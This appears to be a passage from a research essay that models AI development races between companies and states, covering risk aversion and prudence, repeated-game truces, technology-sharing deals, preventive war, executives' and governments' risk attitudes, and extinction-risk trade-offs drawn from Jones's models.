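Whether risk aversion reduces spending on winning depends on what economists call prudence. A prudent person would rather face a given unavoidable gamble when rich than when poor. Treich (2010), in *Risk-aversion and prudence in rent-seeking games*, showed that in a contest between two equals, risk-averse players spend less than risk-neutral ones if and only if they are prudent. Sahm gives an example of a risk-averse player who is not prudent and cares only about the average and variance of the outcome. At even odds, a slight change in the chance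 of winning does not affect the variance, so this player spends a quarter of the prize, just as a risk-neutral one does.

In practice, risk aversion probably does reduce effort. Risk-averse people tend to be prudent too, and they spent less in most of the experiments that Sahm reviews. *Risk aversion in two-period rent-seeking games* (Menegatti, 2020) also shows that risk aversion can reduce effort without prudence if the players spend in one period and the contest is decided in the next. A race to build an AI system is more like this two-period contest than one in which everything happens at once.

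If caution already lowers effort, a truce saves less. Developers with square-root utility are prudent, and if each starts with 25 units, each spends about 17 competing for a prize of 100, while risk-neutral developers would each spend 25. But a truce that splits the prize also removes the gamble. The race is worth a sure gain of 19 to a developer with square-root utility and 25 to a risk-neutral one, so a free and equal split improves on it by 31 instead of 25. In this example, caution weakens the argument from wasted effort but strengthens the overall case for a deal. Caution makes less difference when the developers start out richer, and if each starts with 100 units, each spends about 24.

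When only one of two developers is cautious, the race is uneven even if their resources are equal. Sahm finds that in a wide range of cases, a player who is more risk-averse and sufficiently prudent spends less than its rival and is more likely to lose.

### Meeting the same rival again

Saving effort makes a truce attractive but not stable in a single contest. Repeated contests can make it stable, and companies that release a new model every few months compete repeatedly. Suppose A and B agree to spend nothing and split each prize, and the first breach ends the agreement for good. A developer that breaks the agreement gets nearly 100 once and 25 in every later contest, while one that keeps it gets 50 each time. Keeping the agreement is the better choice if the chance of another contest is always above two thirds. For the milder agreement, under which each spends 16, a chance above 18% is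 enough.

This reasoning requires future rounds, which a race to a decisive milestone may not have. Abraham and colleagues address this by repeating their game of two speeds until AGI arrives. In each round, each country chooses the baseline or the accelerated pace. With probability p, AGI does not arrive, each country collects an interim return from ordinary progress in AI, and they play again. Otherwise, AGI arrives and each country receives its payoff from the one-shot game. With the numbers used earlier, a country that accelerates alone then receives 16 more on average than it would if both kept to the baseline, before subtracting the shared harm c.

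Let the interim return be C if both keep to the baseline, D if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country has to fix its pace at the start, restraint is an equilibrium when

(1 − p)/p × (16 − c) < C − F

If c is below 16, this requires C to be greater than F, meaning that a country that accelerated alone would earn less in the meantime than if it had kept to the baseline. That could happen if haste were costly or produced faulty products, but it is a strong assumption, since accelerating is supposed to bring faster progress.

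Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can react to each other. Abraham and colleagues study a "grim trigger", under which both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Restraint then holds if

c + p/(1 − p) × (C − D) > (1 − p) × 16 + p × (F − D)

The left side contains the two losses from ending the agreement: the harm c whenever AGI eventually arrives, and the lower interim returns until then. The right side contains the gains from cheating once. The gain of 16 is multiplied by 1 − p because it comes only if AGI arrives before the other country has responded.

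Suppose C is 3, D is 2, F is 4, and c is 1. In the one-shot game, these payoffs would create a prisoner's dilemma with a strong temptation to accelerate.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Average payoff from keeping the agreement | Average payoff from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 117.0 | 99.7 |
| 20% | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| 50% | 63.0 | 70.0 |
| 90% | 60.3 | 73.8 |

The agreement is easier to sustain when the milestone is far off, because a developer that cheats would put years of interim returns at risk and would be unlikely to win the prize before its rival reacts. A developer has little left to lose by cheating when the milestone is close. The agreement holds only if the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below about 20%, and without interim returns that threshold would fall to about 6%.

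Restraint can hold without interim returns if the shared harm, c, is larger. If c is 10 and there are no interim returns, the condition becomes 10 > (1 − p) × 16, so restraint holds as long as AGI has less than a 62.5% chance of arriving in any one round. With the same c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if it is played only once.

A round is best understood as the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. If AGI has a 40% chance of arriving within a year, it has only a 12% chance of arriving within three months. In the example with c = 1, cutting the reaction time from a year to three months lets countries sustain restraint they otherwise couldn't, even with the interim returns divided by four to fit the shorter round.

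A distant milestone helps only if C is greater than D, as Abraham and colleagues point out. If D is greater, two racing countries earn more in the meantime than two patient ones, so the threat to race forever is a weaker deterrent. With C at 2, D at 3, F at 4 and c at 10, restraint holds if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round and fails if it has a 10% chance. It is hard to say whether C or D is greater in practice. Companies that race have better products to sell, but they also spend much more and push down each other's prices.

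Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of AGI and leave a changing chance for later work. Suppose instead that the chance rises and both countries can foresee the round in which their agreement will collapse. In the round before the collapse, the threat of a future race deters neither country from cheating, because the race is coming anyway. Both therefore cheat a round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to the round before that. The agreement can survive longer if neither country knows when the collapse is near.

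Askell and colleagues argue that competition between AI companies is more like a single game if progress is sudden or very fast, but that it could also be a perpetual race to stay ahead. In a perpetual race, the prospect of future dealings gives companies a much stronger reason to cooperate. Askell and colleagues also recommend some forgiveness, because a misunderstanding could otherwise start a cycle of distrust. A grim trigger allows no forgiveness, so after one false alarm both countries would race until the end.

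### Technology in exchange for restraint

A developer can also offer its rival something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models the deal mentioned earlier, in which a leader compensates a weaker rival with technology. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and helps states run them safely.) In the model, two states do research towards a transformative AI system without knowing how many discoveries it will take. Each discovery is useful in itself, but research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. As long as the weaker state does no research, the leader hands over an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

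Both states gain, because only one pays for research and the weaker state receives methods the leader has already tested. The leader also knows that it will reach the milestone first.

Paying the weaker state may not work as well as sharing technology with it. If the leader paid cash, its lead would keep growing until the weaker state was no longer a threat, and the leader would then stop paying. The weaker state would foresee this, so it might refuse the deal or break it while it could still catch up. If sharing technology instead keeps the gap constant, the weaker state can still threaten to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

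The deal can sometimes hold even without inspections. A weaker state that researches in secret has to pay for the work, can't openly use what it finds, and may reveal itself by causing an accident. If the milestone is far away or accidents do serious damage, it does better by accepting the leader's older discoveries.

Parity makes the deal difficult. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works when the weaker state is two discoveries behind. If it is three or more behind, the leader isn't worried enough to share, and if it is only one behind, it has too good a chance of winning to give up. With some other values, a deal is possible at a gap of one, but Stafford and Trager suspect that this happens only because their model counts discoveries in whole numbers. The model always starts with one state ahead, so it includes no deal between exact equals.

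The weaker states had some bargaining power in the negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to being permanently second-class, and American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft from 1967, and the final treaty promised the other states access to civilian nuclear technology. Some historians doubt that the United States saw this as a trade. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was still needed to win over the states that had to forgo the bomb.

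Two developers that are equal overall might still differ in particular fields. If A led in one dangerous line of research and B in another, each could stay out of the field where it was behind in exchange for the other's older results. This would combine two deals of the kind Stafford and Trager describe, and each developer could punish a breach in one field by returning to the race in the other. It would not help if both fields led to the same decisive system, because each developer would still want to build it first.

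### Sabotage and preventive war

States have a further reason for restraint, because a state about to lose a race may attack instead of accepting defeat. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that, because war is costly, both sides normally prefer some settlement to fighting. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. War is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each, so both would do better under any division that gave each more than 30.

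Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fight anyway, and he gave three reasons. First, each state has private information about its strength and an incentive to bluff. Second, a prize may be hard to divide, although he thought states could usually solve this problem. Third, a state may be unable to commit itself to keeping a bargain later. The third reason fits an AI race best. Suppose A is about to complete a system that would raise its chance of winning a war from 50% to 90%. B can get 50 − 20 = 30 by fighting now. After the breakthrough, fighting would be worth 10 − 20 = −10 to B, so A could leave it with nothing. A might sincerely promise B 40, but B has no reason to expect A to keep the promise and may therefore attack first.

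Mutual restraint, or a joint project that gives both states the system at the same time, removes this motive for war by keeping them equally strong. Fearon's argument therefore supports an agreement that preserves parity much more than one that lets the race continue and divides the winnings afterwards.

The threat of sabotage might also keep an agreement in force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. Sabotage would then have the same effect as inspection followed by renewed racing, and could likewise deter cheating even if it often failed.

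This works only if states sabotage racers and leave restrained rivals alone. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. If a state benefits from sabotaging even a partner that keeps its promises, an agreement also has to control sabotage, which is probably hard because a sabotaged training run may look like an accidental failure.

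Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Abraham and colleagues found that repeated play has the opposite effect. In their model, countries choose only their own speed, so more rounds mean more chances to punish a cheat, whereas the countries in Root's model can damage each other directly. Root also finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes dangers to both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

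In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND essay, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience matters because a state that could withstand its rival's breakthrough would have less reason to strike before it happened.

### When a rival's success is worth something

The prize is smaller if each developer would be partly satisfied by the other's victory. Suppose each values its own victory at 100 and the other's at 60, perhaps because both want the technology to cure the same diseases. Each is then competing only for the difference of 40, and in the contest described above would spend 10 instead of 25.

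Similar values make a race milder, but they also reduce what the developers would gain by ending it. If each developer values its own victory at 100 and its rival's at 60, has an even chance of winning, and loses 10 by racing, then the race is worth (100 + 60)/2 − 10 = 70 to each. If an equal split is worth 80, midway between the two victories, it improves on the race by 10 instead of 25. Without the loss from racing, the race would also be worth 80, and similar values would give a risk-neutral developer no reason to prefer a split.

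Caring about the rival's interests goes further than liking what the rival would do with its victory, because it also covers harm to the rival. In Abraham and colleagues' one-shot game, a country does not accelerate alone if the harm c is above 16. Suppose each country cares half as much about the other's payoff as about its own. The gain from overtaking the rival then falls from 16 to 8. Each country also counts half of the harm to its rival, so the total harm it considers is 1.5c, and it holds back if c is above about 5.3. A danger too small to deter selfish developers may therefore deter developers that care only a little about each other. But if c were zero, the gain of 8 would still tempt them to accelerate.

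Askell and colleagues think companies may overestimate how much their interests conflict, and may care too much about relative gains when absolute gains matter more. Correcting these mistakes would make the prize for winning look smaller without changing the technology or anyone's real preferences.

Developers with different aims can also agree to fund something they both value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers a million people who each value a personal project a thousand times as much as a good that everybody values. If they all switch their spending to the common good, each gets a million times as much of it as their own money would buy, which makes each a thousand times better off than if everyone had funded their own project.

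Two developers can't expect anything like this, because one partner can only double the amount spent on the common good. If each has 50 units and values its own project 1.5 times as much as a common good, such as reducing the risk of extinction, each gets 75 from working alone and 100 if both pay for the common good. If each values its own project more than twice as much, there is no gain. Even at 1.5, each has an incentive to free-ride, because a developer that funds its own project while the other pays for the common good gets 75 + 50 = 125. Forethought regards this incentive as surprisingly hard to remove by voluntary contract.

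### If two developers reason alike

One argument for restraint relies on the developers' similarity rather than on promises, punishment or sympathy. Suppose A and B are so alike that they will reach the same conclusion about whether to race, and both know this. Then either both will hold back or both will race. If both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, each should hold back. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

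The argument bears most directly on the prisoner's dilemma. If half the prize is worth 0.71 and a defector wins 80% of the time, ordinary game theory tells each side to race, and both get 0.5. Two superrational developers would hold back and get 0.71. They don't need to be perfect copies. If r is the probability that B's choice will match A's, whichever choice A makes, then A's expected utilities are

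holding back: r × 0.71 + (1 − r) × 0.2

racing: r × 0.5 + (1 − r) × 0.8

Holding back is the better choice if r is above about 74%. Someone who reasons this way treats their own choice as evidence about what the other side will do, which is called evidential decision theory.

Causal decision theorists object that A should consider only what its choice can bring about, and A's choice can't affect B's when neither can see what the other is doing. Whatever B does, A gets more by racing, so A should race even if it is certain that B will make the same choice. Holding back would give A evidence that B is holding back too, but it wouldn't make B any more likely to do so. An evidential theorist can reply that pairs who reason causally predictably get 0.5, while superrational pairs get 0.71. The causal theorist agrees, but adds that neither member of the causal pair could have done better by changing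 only its own choice.

This dispute matters much less if the game is a stag hunt, where restraint is the best reply to restraint. A then only needs good reason to expect B to hold back, and knowing that B thinks as A does could provide it. Even a causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning.

It is doubtful whether real rivals are similar enough for superrational cooperation. Parity in researchers and computing power is weak evidence that two boards or governments make decisions the same way. Companies that hire from the same small group of people may have more in common than two states with different political systems, but in both cases many people who disagree make the decision. The rivals must also respond alike to the superrational argument itself. If B's leaders reason causally, they will race, and a superrational A that holds back will get 0.2. A developer that wanted to exploit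 its rival would also have a strong reason to pretend to be superrational.

Forethought is more hopeful about a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, which involves enormous numbers of agents in distant parts of the universe, or in other universes, whose decisions are correlated with ours. Forethought points out that even a 1% correlation could matter a lot with so many agents, and that free-riding stops being attractive if one's own choice to free-ride is evidence that all the others will too. A single rival is too few to make up for a weak correlation. In the example above, if each choice were equally likely at the outset, a 1% correlation would make r 50.5%, far below the 74% required.

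### What each reason can do

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. One is trust, a company's confidence that the other will cooperate. The other four correspond to the outcomes of a two-by-two game. Cooperation is more likely the more a company gains from mutual cooperation (shared upside), the less it loses by cooperating alone (low exposure), the less it gains by exploiting a cooperative rival (low advantage), and the more it loses from mutual defection (shared downside). They assume that the payoffs already reflect each company's attitude to risk, so aversion to risk over the prize would appear as a larger shared upside.

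Developers prefer joint restraint to racing if the shared upside is worth more than the shared downside. Joint restraint is stable if the shared upside is worth more than the advantage from exploiting a rival. Low exposure and high trust don't affect either comparison, but they make a wary developer more willing to go first.

| Reason | Main factors | Is restraint preferred? | Is restraint stable? |
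|---|---|---|---|
| Saved effort | Shared upside, shared downside | Yes | No, though small cuts need little enforcement |
| Repeated dealing | Low advantage | Only if patience also pays better in the meantime | Yes, while the milestone is distant |
| Technology for restraint | Shared upside, low advantage | Yes, if one side leads | Yes, if the lead is neither too small nor too large |
| Avoiding sabotage or war | Shared downside, low advantage | Yes | Only if attacks are aimed at racers alone |
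| Concern for the rival | Low advantage, low exposure | Only if racing has other costs | Only if racing has other costs |
| Reasoning alike | High trust | No, it assumes this | Yes, for developers that accept the argument |

Trading technology for restraint is the most complete of these bargains, but equally strong developers are the least able to use it. They would have to combine reasons that are incomplete on their own. Saved effort gives them a reason to agree to a truce and repeated dealing gives them a reason to keep it, but this combination works only until the milestone is near.

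Askell and colleagues think cooperation is harder when the two leading companies are nearly level. Each then gains more by exploiting the other's restraint, so each has less reason to trust the other. But equally matched companies also waste the most effort by racing, which gives them a stronger reason to cooperate.

Outside pressure can change the payoffs for companies. Askell and colleagues note that drug companies also gain by being first but don't compete by neglecting safety. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive to sell. These pressures reduce both the advantage of cutting corners alone and the value of everybody doing so. An industry can also police itself, but self-policing seems to need outside backing. Askell and colleagues contrast the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's inspection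 body, with Responsible Care, a less successful programme in the chemical industry. The Institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose sanctions. Rival governments have no regulator above them, so any punishment has to come from each other.

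## Whether companies and governments are risk-averse about such stakes

A punishment works only if it takes away something a developer's decision-makers value. Their preferences also determine s, the value of an equal share. Most examples so far use a square-root curve only because it makes the arithmetic easy. In a real company, founders, executives, directors and investors all influence the decision, and they can value the same bargain very differently.

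### What a company's owners and managers stand to lose

Suppose company A will be worth 100 if it wins the race, 0 if it loses and 50 under an equal split. A founder with square-root utility and no other wealth values the split as much as a chance of about 71% of winning. A shareholder with the same utility who keeps 99% of her wealth elsewhere values it only as much as a chance of about 50%, because even the total loss of A would barely affect her. Diversified shareholders therefore generally want managers to maximise expected value and ignore risks that affect only one company. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model behave this way.

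Diversification gives less protection against an AI race than against ordinary business risks. If the winner took over much of the economy, many of a shareholder's other companies would suffer, and a disaster could destroy all of them. An investor who owns equal stakes in A and B has good reason to want a truce because she pays for the wasted effort on both sides, but risk aversion over the prize gives her no further reason, since she doesn't care which of them wins.

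Limited liability makes gambling more attractive, because shareholders can't lose more than they invested. *Diversification and Endogenous Financial Networks* (2014) illustrates this with two banks. Once the first bank has defaulted, its owners get nothing whether or not the second survives, so they have no reason to care about further losses. If A owed lenders 40, its owners would keep 60 after a victory, 10 after a split and nothing after a defeat. The race would be worth 30 to them on average, three times as much as the split.

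Limited liability also makes a shared catastrophe less of a deterrent. In an earlier example, a 20% chance of a disaster costing each developer 100 reduced the average value of racing from 50 to 20. If the owners can't lose more than their shares, racing is worth an average of 40 to them. They would then accept a safe, equal split only if it wasted less than 20% of the prize, compared with 60% if they had to bear the whole loss.

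Many executives receive stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If the shares end up below that price, the options are worthless, but the executive owes nothing. *Insider Ownership and Dividend Payout Policy* (2020) describes research that links options to risky investments for this reason. The effect depends on the price at which the executive can buy.

| Person | If A wins | Equal split | If A loses | s |
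|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with all their wealth in A | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Shareholder with 1% of her wealth in A | 101 | 100 | 99 | 0.50 |
| Risk-neutral owner, if A owes 40 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Executive with options to buy at 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Executive with options to buy at 10 | 90 | 40 | 0 | 0.67 |

The founder, the diversified shareholder and both executives have square-root utility. An executive with options to buy at 50 gains nothing from the split and always prefers to race. One who received options when the company was worth only 10 already has a large gain to protect, and prefers the split. *Non-concave Corporate Management with Option Incentives under Value-at-Risk Constraint* (2026) cites Carpenter's result that a risk-averse fund manager paid with a call option sometimes chooses less risk than they would without it, which fits this pattern.

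Directors usually own little of the company, so they gain little from a victory but could lose their reputations in a disaster. Venture capital funds are far more willing to take risks, because they expect most of their investments to fail and a few enormous successes to pay for the rest. A company's behaviour may therefore depend more on who has the votes than on anybody's temperament.

### Evidence on executives

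Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, tested whether options make chief executives take more risks. They studied companies that set option grants for several years at a time, fixing either the number granted each year or their value. Under these arrangements, the timing of large grants has little to do with the company's current plans. This avoids a problem with simply comparing companies, which is that a company planning a risky strategy may choose to pay in options. They found that granting 10% more new options raised the volatility of a company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%, mostly because the company borrowed more. This is evidence that pay affects risk-taking, but borrowing more is a much smaller risk than staking the company on a race.

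Chief executives also seem to be more tolerant of risk than other people even before they are paid in options. Graham, Harvey and Puri (2013), in *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions*, gave personality tests to chief executives and chief financial officers in the United States and abroad, and found that the chief executives were much more tolerant of risk than members of the public of similar age. *CEOs Are Different from Us (and from CFOs)* (The Daily Stat, 2013), which describes a sample of about 1,000 American business leaders, reports that 9.8% of chief executives were classed as risk-averse, compared with 64% of the public.

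More risk-tolerant chief executives made more acquisitions and were more likely to run fast-growing companies, as the leading AI developers are. Graham and colleagues suggest that companies that want to pay managers in bonuses and shares prefer risk-tolerant ones, because risk-averse managers demand more compensation for accepting uncertain pay. But the survey was conducted only once, so it can't establish whether risk-tolerant people seek out growing companies or become risk-tolerant by running them. Executives may also have given the answers they thought researchers wanted.

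Senior executives appeared more cautious in another survey, which offered 1,106 of them a hypothetical choice between a guaranteed $2,250 and an even chance of $5,250 or nothing. The gamble was worth $2,625 on average, but 51% chose the guaranteed payment and only 28% chose the gamble (Fortune, *Time to rethink long term incentives for executives*, 2012). *Ambitious but risk averse* (Allas and Roper, 2026), a study of Britain's investment gap, also describes British managers as risk-averse.

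These results are compatible. Executives can be bolder than the public and still dislike gambles. Rabin's argument implies that refusing a gamble over a few thousand dollars shows very little about how executives value a second billion dollars.

Some apparent boldness may also come from misjudging the odds. Over ten years, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked executives for ranges that they were 80% sure would contain future stock market returns. In the more than 13,300 forecasts reported in *Managerial Miscalibration*, the true return fell within the range only 36% of the time. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business reported that 80% of American chief executives were "very optimistic", compared with 65% of chief financial officers. An optimistic executive may race because they expect to win, even if they would gladly settle if they believed the odds were even.

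Executives' own attitudes to risk affect company policy. In *A View Inside Corporate Risk Management*, Bodnar, Giambona and colleagues (2019) asked managers why their companies protect themselves against risk, and concluded that the managers' personal risk aversion was part of the reason. So a company doesn't necessarily behave as its diversified shareholders would like.

### When a government thinks it is losing

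The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that the same people could avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), 80% of respondents preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average.

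In prospect theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point, often what they already have or expect to have. A loss matters more to them than an equal gain, and each further unit of either matters a little less than the one before. In a later paper (1992), Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person in their experiments valued a gain of x at x^0.88 and a loss of x at −2.25 × x^0.88.

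Suppose a state behaves the same way and faces an even race for 100 units. Whether it prefers an equal split depends on its reference point.

| Outcome the state treats as normal | Value of an equal split, s | Smallest sure share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 45.5 |
| Parity (50) | 0.69 | 38.3 |
| Dominance (100) | 0.46 | 54.5 |

A state that thinks of parity as normal has the most to fear from the race and is the most willing to settle. A state that thinks of dominance as normal sees an equal split as a certain loss of 50, and would rather gamble on losing nothing. With these numbers, a state prefers the race if it regards more than about 83 units as its due. (Tversky and Kahneman also found that people give an even chance less than its full weight. Including this would make a state that expects nothing even more cautious and one that expects dominance even more eager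 to gamble.)

The rivals' reference points also determine whether any deal is possible. With 100 units to divide, two states that accept parity need a total of 77 to agree to a deal. If one accepts parity and the other expects dominance, they need 93, which leaves little to bargain over. If both expect dominance, they need 109, so no deal can satisfy both.

Kahneman and Tversky remarked that someone who hasn't come to terms with a loss may accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. Similarly, a country whose rival has just caught up may still treat its old lead as normal, so it may be most inclined to gamble just as parity arrives. This is a problem for Goldstein and Salib's argument that countries should race less when the contest is close. If countries do react this way, a deal should become easier once both governments are used to being equals. Presentation could matter too, since a joint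 laboratory can be described to the former leader as protection from defeat or as the surrender of its lead.

In *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998), the political scientist Rose McDermott argued that American presidents took greater risks when they saw themselves as facing losses. She thought Jimmy Carter was in this position in April 1980, when months of negotiation had failed to free the American hostages in Iran and his popularity had fallen, and that this led him to order a rescue mission with a high risk of failure. The mission was abandoned in the desert, and eight servicemen died. By contrast, McDermott judged that Eisenhower was in a position of gain during the Suez crisis of 1956, when he cautiously refused to support the British and French attack on Egypt.

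The cases fit prospect theory, but they also fit other explanations. Nobody measured Carter's reference point, so a historian has to infer it from the same record that contains the decision. A president with ordinary, consistent preferences could also choose a dangerous rescue if he thought the hostages' situation was bad enough. Jack Levy raised difficulties like these in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* (1997).

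Experiments on politicians avoid some of these problems. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, found that Dutch members of parliament departed from expected utility in the direction prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people do. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, found that describing the same risky choice in terms of gains or losses strongly affected what legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel chose. These experiments are better evidence about individual politicians than the historical cases, but the stakes were tiny compared with war or technological dominance, and governments decide in groups.

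A leader's private interests can produce the same behaviour without any psychological effect. If voters or colleagues would remove a leader who accepted anything less than victory, a split is as bad for the leader as a defeat. The leader's s is then 0, as it is for the executive with options to buy at 50. Political scientists call this behaviour gambling for resurrection.

### Values that grow with resources

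Some people would value additional resources equally no matter how much they already had. For example, a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible could use a second galaxy in the same way as the first, so twice the resources would be worth twice as much. Such a person isn't risk-averse, even when the prize is enormous. They value half the galaxies half as much as all of them, so s is 0.5, as it is for any risk-neutral developer.

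Most people's wants are much easier to satisfy. Someone who wants a long and comfortable life for themselves and their family could get it with a tiny fraction of what advanced AI might produce. Their s for an equal split is close to 1, so they have almost nothing to gain by racing for the rest.

Many people probably have both kinds of wants, and someone who does can be extremely cautious about ruin but risk-neutral about losing a race that wouldn't ruin them. Suppose 90% of a founder's utility comes from ordinary wants, which one unit of a prize of 100 fully satisfies. The other 10% comes from shaping the future, and rises in proportion to the founder's share. If the loser gets nothing, the value of an equal split, s, is 0.95, because the split secures the founder's ordinary wants. If the winner would leave the loser one unit, those wants are secure either way. Only the founder's influence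 over the future is then at stake, so s falls to 0.5, the risk-neutral value.

A utilitarian whose values grow with resources would also judge a permanent halt very differently from a temporary one. If a permanent halt would confine people to Earth, she would accept almost any risk of extinction short of certainty for a chance to settle other galaxies. But if a delay of some decades made development safer, she would lose only a negligible part of the future by waiting, whereas extinction would lose her all of it. She could then be more patient than someone who hopes that AI will save their own life.

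### How much risk of extinction growth is worth

Jones, a Stanford economist, worked out in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) how the curvature of utility affects the chance of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. Jones measures curvature by a coefficient, γ, which is 0 for linear utility, 0.5 for square-root utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, however much people consume.

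In the first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of human extinction. A planner acting for everybody decides when to stop. The planner should continue as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about six. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need for more goods. It rises slowly with logarithmic utility and much faster if γ is higher.

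| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead, the planner shouldn't use the AI at all for any of these values of γ. Jones chose both risk figures for illustration.

A second model replaces the yearly risk of extinction with a one-time risk. Without AI, growth is 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. These are the highest chances of extinction that the planner should accept.

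| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and life expectancy of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies hardly any more risk than fast growth does, because utility is already near its ceiling. Longer lives justify much more risk because, like avoiding extinction, they protect people from death, so their value doesn't shrink as people get richer. If the planner also gives much more weight to the future, doubling life expectancy can justify a chance of extinction above 90%, even when γ is 3.

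If γ is 1 or less, the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for immediate infinite consumption. The square-root utility that makes a developer so willing to share a prize falls in this range. A developer who prefers half the prize to an even chance of all of it may therefore still not be cautious about extinction.

So it matters a great deal whether the people in charge have a γ nearer 1 or 2. In a well-known survey question, Barsky and colleagues, whose 1997 study supplied Graham and colleagues' figures for the public, asked people whether they would exchange a secure income for a job with an even chance of doubling it for life or cutting it by a third. Anyone with a γ above 2 should refuse, and anyone below 2 should accept. Chief executives' greater tolerance of risk suggests that their γ is lower than the public's, though a question about income may be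 a poor guide to how they weigh extinction. In the 2025 talk *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones put a question in parentheses beside the 33% result for logarithmic utility: "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?"

### From one planner to two rivals

Jones's planner has no rival, but the model can be used to calculate how bad a disaster is compared with success, which the analysis of a halt needed. Jones's limits correspond to the threshold for a halt, W/(W + D), calculated for a whole society. With 10% growth and no change in life expectancy, extinction is about 19 times as bad as success is good if γ is 2, but less than twice as bad if γ is 1.01.

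A developer's threshold could be higher than the planner's. Winning would bring it power over its rival as well as economic growth, and Jones counts only the growth. A developer might also give little weight to other people's deaths, although extinction would kill its own leaders too.

Two countries with equal computing power may also accept different levels of risk if one is richer. In Jones's first model, people who consume less gain more from growth and so should accept more risk. With a γ of 2, a society half as rich as the United States should use the AI for about 11 years instead of 4.5 and accept an 11% chance of extinction instead of 4%.

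*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a student's draft, adds a second team to Jones's model. Each team chooses how much AI to use, and the winner's choice determines growth and danger for everyone. The loser gets a fixed fraction of the winner's consumption. To keep its rival from overtaking it, the leading team uses more AI until both teams would be so rich that the rival no longer thinks winning is worth the added danger.

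Currie's formulas give the following chances of extinction if the loser consumes 30% less than the winner. The lead is measured in years of AI-driven growth.

| | Planner | Race with a lead of 1.8 | Race with a lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 33% | 75% | Almost 100% |
| γ = 2 | 4% | 12% | 34% |

More curvature makes the race much safer, because rich teams care less about becoming richer. But the danger rises towards certainty as the lead shrinks to zero, whatever the teams' γ. When the teams are nearly level, overtaking adds hardly any danger, so the leader has to accept much more danger to make overtaking unattractive. In this model, risk aversion can therefore make an agreement between equals more valuable, but it can't replace one.

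The result depends on the assumption that the smallest advantage decides the race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Currie also assumes that each additional year of AI use is as dangerous as the last, but thinks rising danger would be a more realistic deterrent.

### Measuring s directly

None of the surveys and experiments described here included the people who run the leading AI companies or the officials who would negotiate for governments. The executives were mostly from ordinary businesses, and the legislators faced hypothetical or small stakes. Experimenters have measured risk attitudes in players of simplified race games, but those players did not stand to lose a company or a country.

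In principle, a researcher could measure s directly by asking a leader what chance of winning would make racing exactly as attractive as a guaranteed equal share. An answer of 70% means an s of 0.7. The question needs no unit for power or security, so it avoids O'Neill's objection. The researcher could also ask it twice, describing the share first as protection from defeat and then as the loss of a lead, to see how much the answer depends on the reference point.

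Honest answers would be harder to get. A leader who wants to seem trustworthy has reason to exaggerate s, since a developer that values its share highly is less likely to cheat. A leader who wants a larger share has reason to understate s and appear ready to race. A confidential survey would reduce both problems, but it would have to include whoever can overrule the chief executive or the negotiator.

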